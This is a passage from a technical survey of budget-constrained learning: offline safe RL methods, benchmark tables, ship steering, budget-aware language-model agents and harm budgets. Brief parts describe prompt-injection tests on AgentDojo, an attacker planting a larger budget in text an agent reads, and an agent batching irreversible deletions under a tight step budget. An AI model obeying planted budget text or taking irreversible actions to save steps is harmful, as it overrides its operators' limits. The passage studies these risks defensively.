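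Koirala and colleagues use a simpler method, LSPC, to keep a policy cautious. They first train a network to reproduce recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to low costs. This network turns a short code into an action, and codes near zero produce typical safe actions. They then train a second network to choose the code with the highest reward within a small range around zero.

LSPC does not take the budget as an input, so it drives the same way whether the operator allows a cost of 10 or 40. A designer can widen the range of codes to allow riskier driving, but this width is not in units of cost, so the designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error, as with a penalty weight.

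### Budget-Conditioned Reachability

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Janaka Brahmanage and Akshat Kumar use a check much like the one in CAPS, but apply it during training. Their policy therefore learns to earn as much reward as it can with the actions that the check allows. They call the method Budget-Conditioned Reachability, or BCRL when it learns from data. It has three steps:

1. Learn the lowest achievable future cost from each state, $V_C^*(s)$, and after each action, $Q_C^*(s,a)$. This step ignores reward.
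2. Give each recorded step a random budget of at least $Q_C^*(s,a)$, and calculate the budget for the next state.
3. Train a policy for reward on these steps, with the budget as part of the state.

Every recorded step remains usable, because some budget is always large enough for it. But a costly action appears only with large budgets. If overtaking has a minimum cost of 0.15, the policy is trained on examples of it only at budgets of 0.15 and above.

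Learning cost separately from reward also makes training more stable. In a Lagrangian method, the cost estimate depends on the policy, the policy depends on the multiplier, and the multiplier depends on the cost estimate. Here, the minimum cost doesn't depend on the policy.

For the third step, Brahmanage and Kumar use implicit Q-learning, an existing algorithm that never has to evaluate an action that isn't in the recorded data. Training took 7 to 18 minutes per task, compared with two to three hours for some of the other methods. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends the same algorithm to constrained problems.

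#### Why the budget needs a special update

When outcomes are random, the budget for the next state comes from the formula that the section on exact planning introduced:

$$\beta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\beta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar call this soft budget tracking and write $\delta$ for the budget. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the car has a budget of 0.18 when it closes up behind the lorry. Closing up has no immediate cost, but with probability 1/4 the car then has to swerve, which leaves a minimum future cost of 0.4. Otherwise the minimum future cost is 0. The minimum cost of closing up is therefore $0.9\times0.25\times0.4=0.09$, which is within the budget.

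Subtraction would give a budget of $0.18/0.9=0.2$ in both cases. After a swerve, the car can't meet that budget and incurs a cost of at least 0.4. On the clear road, it may use the full 0.2. If it does, the expected discounted cost is at least $0.9\,(0.25\times0.4+0.75\times0.2)=0.225$, a quarter more than the budget of 0.18.

With the soft update, the spare budget is $(0.18-0.09)/0.9=0.1$ in both cases. The car gets a budget of 0.5 after a swerve and 0.1 on the clear road. It can meet both budgets, and the expected discounted cost is at most $0.9\,(0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1)=0.18$, which equals the original budget.

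The same calculation works for any action. The immediate cost plus the discounted average of the next budgets is

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\beta']=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')]+\beta-Q_C^*(s,a)=\beta,$$

because the first two terms on the right add up to $Q_C^*(s,a)$. Repeating the argument over more and more steps proves Theorem 3.8. If the limit is achievable at all, a policy that takes only allowed actions always has another allowed action available, and its expected cost stays within the limit. This holds for every such policy, however badly it chooses among the allowed actions.

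The starting budget follows the same principle. Runs that begin in dangerous states get more than the overall limit and runs that begin in safe states get less, so that the average starting budget equals the limit.

#### Where the guarantee is too strict

The theorem achieves this by excluding some policies that also meet the limit. In the first section's example, the best policy for a budget of 0.1 overtakes on a quarter of its trips and earns 11.5. Overtaking has an expected cost of 0.4, so BCRL forbids it at that budget, and the car always stays in lane and earns 10. The operator can recover the difference by randomly setting the starting budget to 0.4 on a quarter of trips and 0 on the rest.

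Splitting the spare budget equally among the next states also loses some reward, though only a little in the grid-world test described in the section on exact planning. In that test, the method met the limit wherever any policy could.

Brahmanage and Kumar extend the method to several costs by keeping a budget for each and allowing only actions that pass every check. This can rule out every action even when the budgets can be met together. Suppose one action uses 1 unit of fuel and adds no risk, another adds 1 unit of risk and uses no fuel, and both budgets are 0.5. Each budget can be met on its own, but neither action passes both checks, so the car has no allowed action. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability would meet both limits on average.

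#### What changes in practice

The benchmark runs did not use the soft update to track the budget. At each step, the software instead recalculated the budget from the actual cost so far:

$$\beta_t=\frac{B-C_t}{H-t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the limit for the run, $C_t$ is the cost so far and $H$ is the maximum number of steps. The first factor spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps. The second converts the result to a discounted total, since the network learned from discounted costs. With a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the run starts with a discounted budget of about 2.

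This is another form of subtraction, so Theorem 3.8 doesn't cover these runs. If a run exceeds its limit, the formula also produces a negative budget, which should never have appeared in the network's training data.

Nothing blocks a forbidden action at run time. The policy avoids such actions only because its training data contained no examples of them at that budget. Brahmanage and Kumar found this was enough in their tests, but a cautious designer could add a check like the one in CAPS.

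### Results on 38 tasks

DSRL is a public benchmark for learning safe behaviour from recorded data. Its tasks come from three families of simulators. In SafetyGym, robots mostly navigate to goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. BulletGym contains running and circling tasks like those used to test CCPO, and MetaDrive simulates driving in traffic.

Brahmanage and Kumar compared five methods on all 38 tasks. Each result is an average over three limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other families. In the table, the first number in each pair is the reward, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best recorded run. The second is the cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

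| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 34 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 | 22 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 | 20 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 38 |

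Brahmanage and Kumar chose these methods for comparison because they can all supposedly handle different budgets. However, a method that accepts any budget as an input can still exceed it. On average, CDT and CCAC exceeded the limit in two of the three families, and LSPC did so in all three.

CCAC's result is consistent with its perfect record in Guo and colleagues. It stayed within the limit here as well on the nine tasks from that paper. Most of its failures were on the SafetyGym navigation tasks, which the earlier test did not include. On one of them, its cost was more than 11 times the limit. Guo and colleagues had warned that generating artificial data could become a bottleneck when states and actions have many dimensions, which may explain these failures. In MetaDrive, CCAC kept its costs low but earned no reward.

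LSPC's poor result has more to do with the training procedure. Koirala and colleagues reported average costs below 0.3 times the limit in each family, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. They trained for a million steps, tested the policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported results for the best version. Brahmanage and Kumar trained for 100,000 or 200,000 steps and used the final version, since a designer with only recorded data can't test each version in a simulator. When they repeated the comparison with the longer procedure, LSPC met the limit on all but one task, where it exceeded the limit by 1%.

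#### How far to trust the perfect score

BCRL's reward advantage over CAPS comes almost entirely from MetaDrive. In the other two families, the methods' rewards differ by at most 0.02, but BCRL has lower costs.

The soft update can't explain the MetaDrive result, because BCRL used plain subtraction there. With the soft update, its reward fell from 0.69 to 0.48, which Brahmanage and Kumar attribute to MetaDrive's deterministic transitions. But in theory the two updates are identical when nothing is random, so the gap must come from errors in the learned cost estimates or from other details of training.

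In the two families with random outcomes, the version trained with subtraction also met the limit on all 29 tasks, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether the soft update improves safety. The best evidence that it does is still the proof and the grid world.

The perfect score also depends on well-chosen settings. One setting controls how strongly the cost estimate leans towards the lowest-cost recorded actions. On BallRun, a BulletGym task, changing it from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the limit. A similar change to the corresponding setting for reward raised the cost to 3.30 times the limit.

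Lowering the cost setting makes future costs look smaller, so more actions pass the check. Brahmanage and Kumar describe lower values as more conservative, but in six of the eight tasks they tested, the actual cost fell steadily as they raised the setting.

They found these settings through manual experiments and an automated search. If the search ran policies in the simulator, it used the same kind of help that they did not allow for LSPC. A designer with only recordings would have to choose the settings without that help.

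A poorly trained cost estimate can also lead the policy to exceed its limit. On two of the six tasks Brahmanage and Kumar tested, where a car has to drive in a circle, stopping the estimate's training at 20% raised the cost from about 0.5 times the limit to more than 2.4 times. They call the effect of stopping early minor, and it was fairly small on the other four tasks.

Averaging over three limits can also hide violations at the tightest one. Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS and CDT at each level separately:

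| Limit (SafetyGym / other families) | CAPS: tasks within limit | CDT: tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

CAPS did well at generous limits but failed on more than half of the tasks at the strictest limit. The CAPS paper calls this reasonable because the benchmark was designed for higher limits. But safety applications often need strict limits, so a designer should ask for results at each limit instead of an average.

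Results also varied widely between runs. On PointButton1, a SafetyGym task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Some runs must therefore have had costs several times the limit, even though the average was below it.

### Steering ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested four of the methods on recorded ship traffic. The data contain around 125,000 routes that tankers and cargo ships took over about two years in one of the busiest parts of the Singapore Strait. The policy earns a reward of 100 for reaching its destination. Each ten-second step that ends within 555 metres of another vessel has a cost of 1. Experts consider vessels that near each other to be in a close-quarters situation, though not necessarily about to collide.

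The test used the most crowded fifth of the scenarios, with 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

| | Time in close quarters | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |

BCRL reached its destination more often than the other methods and stayed closest to the captains' routes. It spent slightly less time near other ships than the captains did, but CAPS spent less still. CCAC spent the least, but it never reached its destination, and it averaged about 42 knots, nearly five times the captains' average speed.

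The other ships in the simulation replay their recorded routes, so they don't react to the ship under test. A real captain might turn away from an approaching vessel or into its path. The comparison also has only one result for each method, so it doesn't show whether a smaller budget would make BCRL keep a greater distance.

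## Language-model agents given a budget at run time

The policies in the previous sections take the budget as a number alongside the state. A language model takes text as input, so a designer can write the budget into that text. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, does this with agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns by writing code or calling software tools.

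The budgets in these experiments limit steps, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), not harm. An agent could email someone's password to a stranger in three steps and stay within a budget of ten. But these resources are much easier to count than harm, so the experiments are a good test of whether a language model can learn to follow an adjustable budget at all.

### How the agent sees its budget

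The prompt states the task and the total budget. After each turn, the software subtracts what the turn used and writes the remaining budget into the agent's next observation. Under a step budget, every turn uses one unit. Under a tool-call budget, a turn uses one unit for each call the agent's code made, and under a token budget, one for each token the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The agent can't see the full state of the apps it works in, so its policy depends on the whole history of observations as well as the total and remaining budget.

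Subtracting past costs from the budget can break a limit on expected cost when outcomes are random. It is the right rule for these agents because the limit applies to each run and the software has the exact cost of each turn.

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B). Most of the tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The others used BabyAI, a grid world described in text. They trained each policy on one environment and one kind of resource, with six budget sizes.

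To choose the budgets for AppWorld, they first trained a model on success alone and measured how much it used. About 99% of its runs went over the smallest budget, and about 90% stayed within the largest. For the 9B model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

### Why each budget needs its own constraint

Suppose an agent may exceed its budget in at most 5% of runs, averaged over six equally common budgets. It could overspend in 30% of runs at the tightest budget, say 10 steps, and never at the other five, and still meet the 5% limit. Training would push the agent in this direction, because extra steps gain the most successes where the budget is tight, and at generous budgets the agent would mostly have complied anyway.

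Lamb and colleagues therefore write a separate constraint for each budget $b$ used in training:

$$\Pr(C>b\mid\text{budget }b)\le 0.05,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of the run. This still pools compliance over tasks. At any given budget, the agent may overspend on all of the hardest 5% of tasks if it complies on the rest, so an operator who cares about one kind of task has to measure compliance on it separately.

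### What a slight overspend should earn

The agent learns about the limit only through its reward. The table compares the ten reward designs in the study. $R$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and $x$ is the cost divided by the budget. The overspend is $o=\max(0,x-1)$, and $v$ is 1 if the run overspent and 0 otherwise. $\Lambda_b$ is a penalty weight that the algorithm learns for each budget, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

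The middle columns give the return when a run goes 10% over budget, for example 22 steps on a budget of 20. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the design's rate of success within budget and the best design's rate at the same budget.

| Design | Return | Success, 10% over | Failure, 10% over | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $R-\tfrac12\min(o,1)-\Lambda_b v$ | 0.45 to 0.95 | −0.55 to −0.05 | 2.92 |
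| Gate | $R(1-v)$ | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | $R-\min(1,x/2)$ | 0.45 | −0.55 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R+1-2\sigma(2o)$ | 0.90 | −0.10 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | $R-\sigma(2(x-1))$ | 0.45 | −0.55 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2o}$ | 0.82 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | $R(1-v)-v$ | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | $R-\Lambda_b v$ | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | $R$, but the run stops at the limit | 0 | 0 | 7.56 |
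| Linear-Mag | $R-\tfrac12\min(o,1)$ | 0.95 | −0.05 | 14.01 |

During training, the agent makes eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. The algorithm then makes attempts with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely. Under Linear-Mag, a successful attempt that exceeds the budget by 10% earns 0.95, almost as much as one within budget, so the agent has little reason to economise.

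Gate and Trunc both give an overspending run nothing, yet Gate did much better. Trunc cuts the run off at the limit, so the agent never trains on what it would have done next. Gate lets the run finish and then marks all of it down, including the steps past the limit, whenever another attempt in the group succeeded within budget. Trunc also guarantees perfect compliance during training, which therefore says nothing about whether the agent has learned to stop by itself. (Its advantage is that shorter runs need less computation.)

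Early in training, when the budget is tight, Gate's eight attempts can all exceed it. They then all earn 0, and the agent learns nothing from them. Rate has a similar problem because it applies the same penalty to all eight. Dual adds a graded penalty, so an attempt that goes 10% over budget scores better than one that goes 50% over.

The price in Rate and Dual works like a Lagrange multiplier for each budget. It rises when the agent exceeds that budget in more than 5% of runs, and falls otherwise. Both designs cap the price so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. Once the price reaches the cap, the agent may keep overspending in more than 5% of runs.

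Gate-Neg drops that safeguard and generally gave the best compliance, but it also lowered the success rate somewhat. A simple example suggests why. Suppose an agent near its limit can either give up or carry on, in which case it finishes within budget with probability $p$ and overspends otherwise. Under Gate, carrying on has expected reward $p$ and giving up earns 0, so the agent should always carry on. Under Gate-Neg, carrying on has expected reward $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half, so the agent learns to abandon even tasks it would have finished within budget nearly half the time.

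The choice between Gate and Gate-Neg depends on whether the software stops the agent at its limit after deployment. If it does, a failed attempt to finish does no extra damage, and Gate makes more sense. If nothing stops the agent and overruns do a lot of damage, Gate-Neg may be the better choice even though it succeeds less often.

The finer rankings are unreliable because most of the comparisons used one training run per design. When Lamb and colleagues retrained Linear-Mag with two more random seeds, success at intermediate budgets varied by about ten points, far more than the 0.41-point gap between Dual and Gate. Gate is therefore a sensible default, since it is easier to implement.

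### What training changed

The untrained models usually failed to complete tasks within budget, even when the prompt stated the budget. With a budget of 36 steps, more than any used in training, the 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. Training on success alone improved these results, but the resulting agent used about the same number of steps whatever budget the prompt gave it.

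Agents trained with the stronger budget-based rewards complied with the budget more often and succeeded within it more often. They generally used more steps and tokens when their budget allowed more, especially on hard tasks. The number of tool calls depended mostly on task difficulty.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual learned to put several tool calls into one step. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt also recommended batching.

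Batching saves steps, but the agent sees no results until the whole batch has run. One agent with two steps left put several deletions in a single block of code. A tight step budget could therefore make an agent less careful about actions it can't undo, a risk designers should watch for when they use such budgets to save money.

The agents also handled step and tool-call budgets outside the training range. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the 9B model's success kept rising as the budget grew past 29 steps, the largest it was trained on. The improvement carried over without retraining to ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks with email, calendars and contacts. Lamb and colleagues gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, so this tests transfer to new tasks and tools but not to a new interface.

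No design made agents comply perfectly with their budgets, and enforcing a strict limit still requires software that cuts the agent off. Since every trained agent also received detailed advice on how to save its budget, the experiments can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the rewards.

### Prompting alone, and training for one length

Larger models can make some use of a budget without any training. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Budget Tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Budget Tracker adds a short status line after every tool response, showing how much of the budget has been used and how much remains. It improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, though often by only a point or two.

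On BrowseComp, one of those benchmarks, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent without the tracker got 10.3% of questions right when allowed 10 uses of each tool and 12.6% when allowed 100. It often stopped early because it had no information about how many uses remained. With the tracker, the agent got 12.8% right with 10 uses of each tool, and each question cost 6.8 cents, compared with 9.9 cents for the 100-use run without the tracker.

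These results are consistent with the failure of the untrained Qwen models. In the search experiments, the software enforced the budget, so the agent only had to use it well. The models were also much larger, though weaker than the best available now, so prompting may achieve more today. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses training for search agents too, and reports that a single agent adapted to budgets it had not seen in training, across seven benchmarks.

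Other work trains a model for one budget only. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length of a model's answers to mathematical problems. It uses the Lagrangian method but applies the penalty only to tokens beyond the budget, because penalising every token led the model to give extremely short answers.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its answers by 52% on average, and its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. The budget applied to the average answer length on the training questions. On the four test sets, which were harder overall, answers averaged 2,462 tokens. The average was 1,556 tokens on one set and 3,976 on another, which consisted of difficult competition problems.

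### Budgets for harmful output

A harm budget requires a measure of harm, which for language models is usually a score from a second model. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that uses such scores to steer a model without retraining it. InferenceGuard adds the remaining harm budget to the state and reduces it by the harm score of each new token. It samples several continuations, a block of tokens at a time, and keeps the most promising. A small network, the critic, predicts whether each continuation will end with budget left and how helpful the finished response will be. Continuations that the critic expects to exceed the budget get a large penalty.

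Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability one if its expected cost is finite. In practice, the search tries a limited number of continuations and relies on an imperfect critic. It kept 91.04% of responses within a budget of 10 for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B, which already had safety training.

The working system falls short of the theorem in 9% of cases. A response counts as safe if its harm score is low enough, so the scorer's mistakes affect these figures. The budget is also in the scorer's units, so an operator can't easily tell what a budget of 10 permits. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) for future work.

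Some related methods let the operator set other quantities:

- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes a threshold for expected harm and looks for the penalty weight that just meets it when a system picks the best of several responses.
- *Anchored Decoding* (2026) deals with copyright. Its budget limits how far a model's output probabilities may move from those of a safe model, and it divides that budget among the tokens.
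- Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, bound the chance of interfering with a response that would have been safe anyway. A single threshold trades this against the safety of the output.

#### Harm that builds up over several steps

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each seem harmless. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole workflow one harm budget. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores the harm in each. If a weighted average of the worst scores is too high for the remaining budget, the agent has to propose another action. After a few rejections, the system ends the task with a safe default response.

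They tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, the system reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and barely changed the share of tasks completed. On another benchmark, it reduced the success rate of direct attacks, averaged over four models, from 77% to 45%. With all four models, a larger budget let the agent complete more tasks but made it less safe.

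When Pan and colleagues used the ordinary average instead of focusing on the worst outcomes, successful direct attacks on one model rose from 43.5% to 69.75%. But their check covers only the next step. CAPS, the method for robots that checks each action against the budget, also adds the lowest cost still to come. Without this, an agent can use up most of its budget and then find that every way of finishing is too risky. It then has to stop, which is usually harmless during a web search but less so halfway through a bank transfer.

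Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB) uses a budget with a clearer meaning, the share of episodes in which the agent does something harmful. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, score each proposed action and stop the agent the first time the score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay recorded episodes and count how many would have included harm before the stop. They pick the most permissive threshold that satisfies

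$$\frac{1+\text{number of harmful episodes}}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\alpha$ is the budget. With 492 episodes and a budget of 5%, at most 23 may include harm. The expected rate of harm in a new episode is then at most $\alpha$, if new episodes resemble the recorded ones. An attacker who changes tactics to get past the scorer would break that assumption.

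Yu and colleagues also show why the budget should apply to episodes instead of steps. If every 20-step episode contains one harmful action, the rate of harm per step is only 5%. In three of the four settings they report, a gate calibrated on the per-step rate let through as much harm as having no gate.

An operator can change CARB's budget by recalculating the threshold, without retraining, but the agent doesn't adapt to the new budget. A budgeted policy could switch to a safer way of doing the task, whereas CARB can only end the episode, and at strict budgets it ended almost all of them.

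#### When the harm score is wrong

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used two budgets to train a model that reads images and text. One limits how often the model helps with harmful requests, and the other limits how often it refuses harmless ones. With harm budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, the model gave harmful help on 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of test prompts designed to elicit it. The rate was 12.2% without a harm budget, so the 20% budget had almost no effect. The model exceeded the 5% budget. Each budget setting needed its own training run.

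Those runs used a scorer whose average was fairly accurate. A second scorer, built from an open model, ranked responses well but estimated the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when it was 2%, so the model appeared to exceed its 10% refusal budget. The refusal constraint's multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to refuse even less, which made the harm budget harder to meet. Harm averaged 7.6% over three training runs, compared with 8.9% for standard training without a budget. After Han corrected the scorer's average using labelled examples, harm was 4.8%.

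If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its limits, the true rate ends up at the budget minus $b$. The same size of error matters more when the budget is tight. If the scorer misses 3 percentage points of harm, the true rate is 23% under a budget of 20%, and 8% under a budget of 5%.

The training algorithm can also cancel the multiplier's effect. Standard group-based training divides each return by the spread of returns in its group. If a response has harm score $p$ and the multiplier is $\lambda$, its return is $1-p-\lambda p=1-(1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the spread removes the factor $1+\lambda$, so raising the multiplier does not change the policy. In Han's runs with this algorithm, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 and harm did not fall. Lamb and colleagues left out this division in their resource experiments.

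#### Who may change the budget

None of these systems trains a single language model to perform as well as possible at every numerical harm budget. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) comes close, with a model that follows a description of the safety requirements supplied at run time. The paper recommends that only authorised users change the description, and only after a review.

The same precaution applies to numerical budgets. If an agent reads its harm budget as text, an attacker who can plant text in a web page or email can also plant a larger budget. Software outside the model should therefore store the real budget and enforce it.

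## Reading the reward–cost curve and choosing a budget

Solving for every budget lets a designer see the reward at each level before picking one. With one fixed limit, the designer finds out how much reward it allows only after training.

The worked example in the section on exact planning produced a curve with corners at (0, 0), (1, 4.2), (1.5, 5) and (2, 5.5), where the first number is the budget and the second is the best expected reward. The slope of each segment is the reward given up per unit of cost avoided. The slope is 1 between budgets of 2 and 1.5, so cutting the budget from 2 to 1.5 gives up 0.5 in total. The slope is 1.6 between 1.5 and 1, and 4.2 between 1 and 0. Because the curve is concave, the slope never falls as the budget gets tighter.

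At a corner of the curve, tightening the budget changes reward at a different rate than loosening it. From a budget of 1.5, tightening loses 1.6 units of reward per unit of cost, while loosening gains only 1. Someone willing to give up 1.3 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost should therefore stay at 1.5.

### Budgets that no penalty weight selects

Training with a penalty weight of 1.3 leads to the same place. The penalised score is the reward minus 1.3 times the cost, which comes to 0, 2.9, 3.05 and 2.9 at the four corners. Any weight strictly between 1 and 1.6 selects 1.5, and each of the other corners has its own range:

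| Penalty weight | Cost of the best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2 |
| Between 1 and 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Between 1.6 and 4.2 | 1 |
| Above 4.2 | 0 |

A designer who wants a cost of 1.2 can't get it this way. At a weight of exactly 1.6, a policy with that cost scores $4.52-1.6\times1.2=2.6$, but the corners at 1 and 1.5 and everything between them also score 2.6, so the training algorithm may return any of these.

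Carrara and colleagues object to weighted sums because of this lack of control. At a weight of 1.6, the line of equal scores runs along a whole segment of the curve. At a weight of 1.3, it touches the curve only at a cost of 1.5, so the answer is unique, but the designer needs the curve to predict it. Lowering the weight from 4.19 to 1.61 has no effect, but lowering it slightly further, to 1.59, raises the cost by half.

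The patrolling task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an extreme case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The solution is to spend a third of the time in each. If the agent is instead scored by a weighted sum of the time it spends in each place, equal weights give every policy the same score, because the agent is always in exactly one of the places. No policy that scores highest under unequal weights solves the task.

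Penalty weights also miss their target in ordinary training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Every penalty weight they tried either fell short of 70% or overshot it and reduced accuracy. The Lagrangian method gave an average of 70% across a broad range of step sizes.

A designer with a set of penalty-trained policies can still reach an average cost of 1.2 by randomising between two of them. Carrara and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. The designer finds the safest policy that exceeds the budget and the riskiest one that meets it, then mixes them. Here, the designer would use the policy with a cost of 1.5 on 40% of runs and the one with a cost of 1 on the rest.

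Without randomising, the best policy for a given budget may not be optimal at any penalty weight. In the same example, the best non-random policy for a budget of 0.5 earns 2, but its point lies below the curve, so some corner always has a higher penalised score. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for limits on the probability of failure, gives a similar case with three actions. The planner picks one action when the penalty is below 125 and another when it is above. No penalty selects the third action, which is the best one within the risk limit.

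Another option is to penalise only the cost above 1.2. In the example, any weight above 1.6 then makes 1.2 the unique best choice, provided the penalty applies to the average cost and not to the cost of each run. Squaring the excess gives a smoother but less exact penalty. With a weight of 10, the best cost is 1.28. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this generally match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

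### Measuring the curve

An exact solver computes the reward–cost curve, but a learned policy comes with only estimates of it, so the designer has to run the policy to measure the curve. The designer should freeze the policy and run it many times at each of several budgets, in scenarios it was not trained on. Using the same scenarios at every budget makes the differences between budgets less noisy.

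*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* plots two curves for each language-model agent on held-out tasks: the share of tasks it completes within budget, and the share of runs that stay within budget when no software cuts them off. The error bands extend one standard deviation either way, so they should miss the true value about a third of the time. Bands for 95% confidence would be about twice as wide.

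Estimating the curve's slope takes many more runs than estimating its height. Suppose the reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and the designer makes 400 independent runs at each of two budgets, 1.5 and 2. Each average has a standard error of 0.25, which is small next to average rewards of 5 and 5.5. But the estimated slope between them is 1 with a standard error of 0.7, so the designer can't distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 1.6, or from one near zero. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 20,000 runs at each budget.

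#### Requested against realised cost

Plotting average cost against the requested budget, as in the earlier test for BFTQ, is useful for any learned policy. *GAS* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, labels the diagonal, where cost equals budget, "Ideal". On the paper's more complex tasks, the average cost of CDT (the transformer that imitates recorded runs) exceeded the budget at tight limits, while at loose limits CDT was too cautious.

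Such a plot can reveal problems that a table of ratios hides. Chemingui and colleagues report costs as multiples of the limit. On PointButton1, where a robot presses buttons among hazards, CDT's figures are 9.56 at a limit of 10, 3.60 at 30 and 1.93 at 60. That looks like steady improvement until one converts the multiples back into costs:

| Requested limit | CDT's cost | CAPS's cost |
|---|---|---|
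| 10 | 96 | 14 |
| 30 | 108 | 11 |
| 60 | 116 | 20 |

CDT behaved nearly the same at every limit, so its ratio of cost to limit fell mostly because the limit grew. CAPS was far safer, but its cost didn't closely follow the requested limit either.

A point well below the diagonal means the policy left part of its budget unused. If the policy earns as much reward as one with no limit, using the rest of the budget would not have increased its reward. If it earns less, it is probably too cautious. Either way, the designer should redraw the reward–cost curve with realised cost on the horizontal axis, since that is the cost people will bear.

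Results need to include the worst overrun as well as the average, because individual runs can go much further over budget. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) is a good example of this reporting. Average spending was 1.1% to 2.5% over budget, depending on the method and the language model, and the worst single run was 8.6% over.

#### Testing the setting that will be used

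For coding agents recovering from a failed attempt, *CodeRescue* (2026) uses calibration examples to choose a setting from a finite grid and guarantees that the expected cost stays within budget. This expectation also averages over possible sets of calibration examples, so an unlucky set can still lead to a setting that exceeds the budget. The paper therefore measures the realised cost again on separate test data.

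When a designer tries many settings and keeps the one that looks safest, that setting may have looked safe only by luck. *ActiveEvidence* (2026) avoids this by freezing a finite set of complete policies before running them on fresh episodes. With high probability, its upper bounds on the chance of a budget violation hold for all the policies at once, so they still apply to whichever policy the designer picks.

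To be 95% confident that one policy exceeds its budget in at most 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 test runs without a violation. To have the same confidence in ten policies at once, the tester can split the 5% error probability equally among them, which raises the number to about 530 runs per policy. The 1% bound applies only if conditions in use resemble those in the test.

### How a learned curve can mislead

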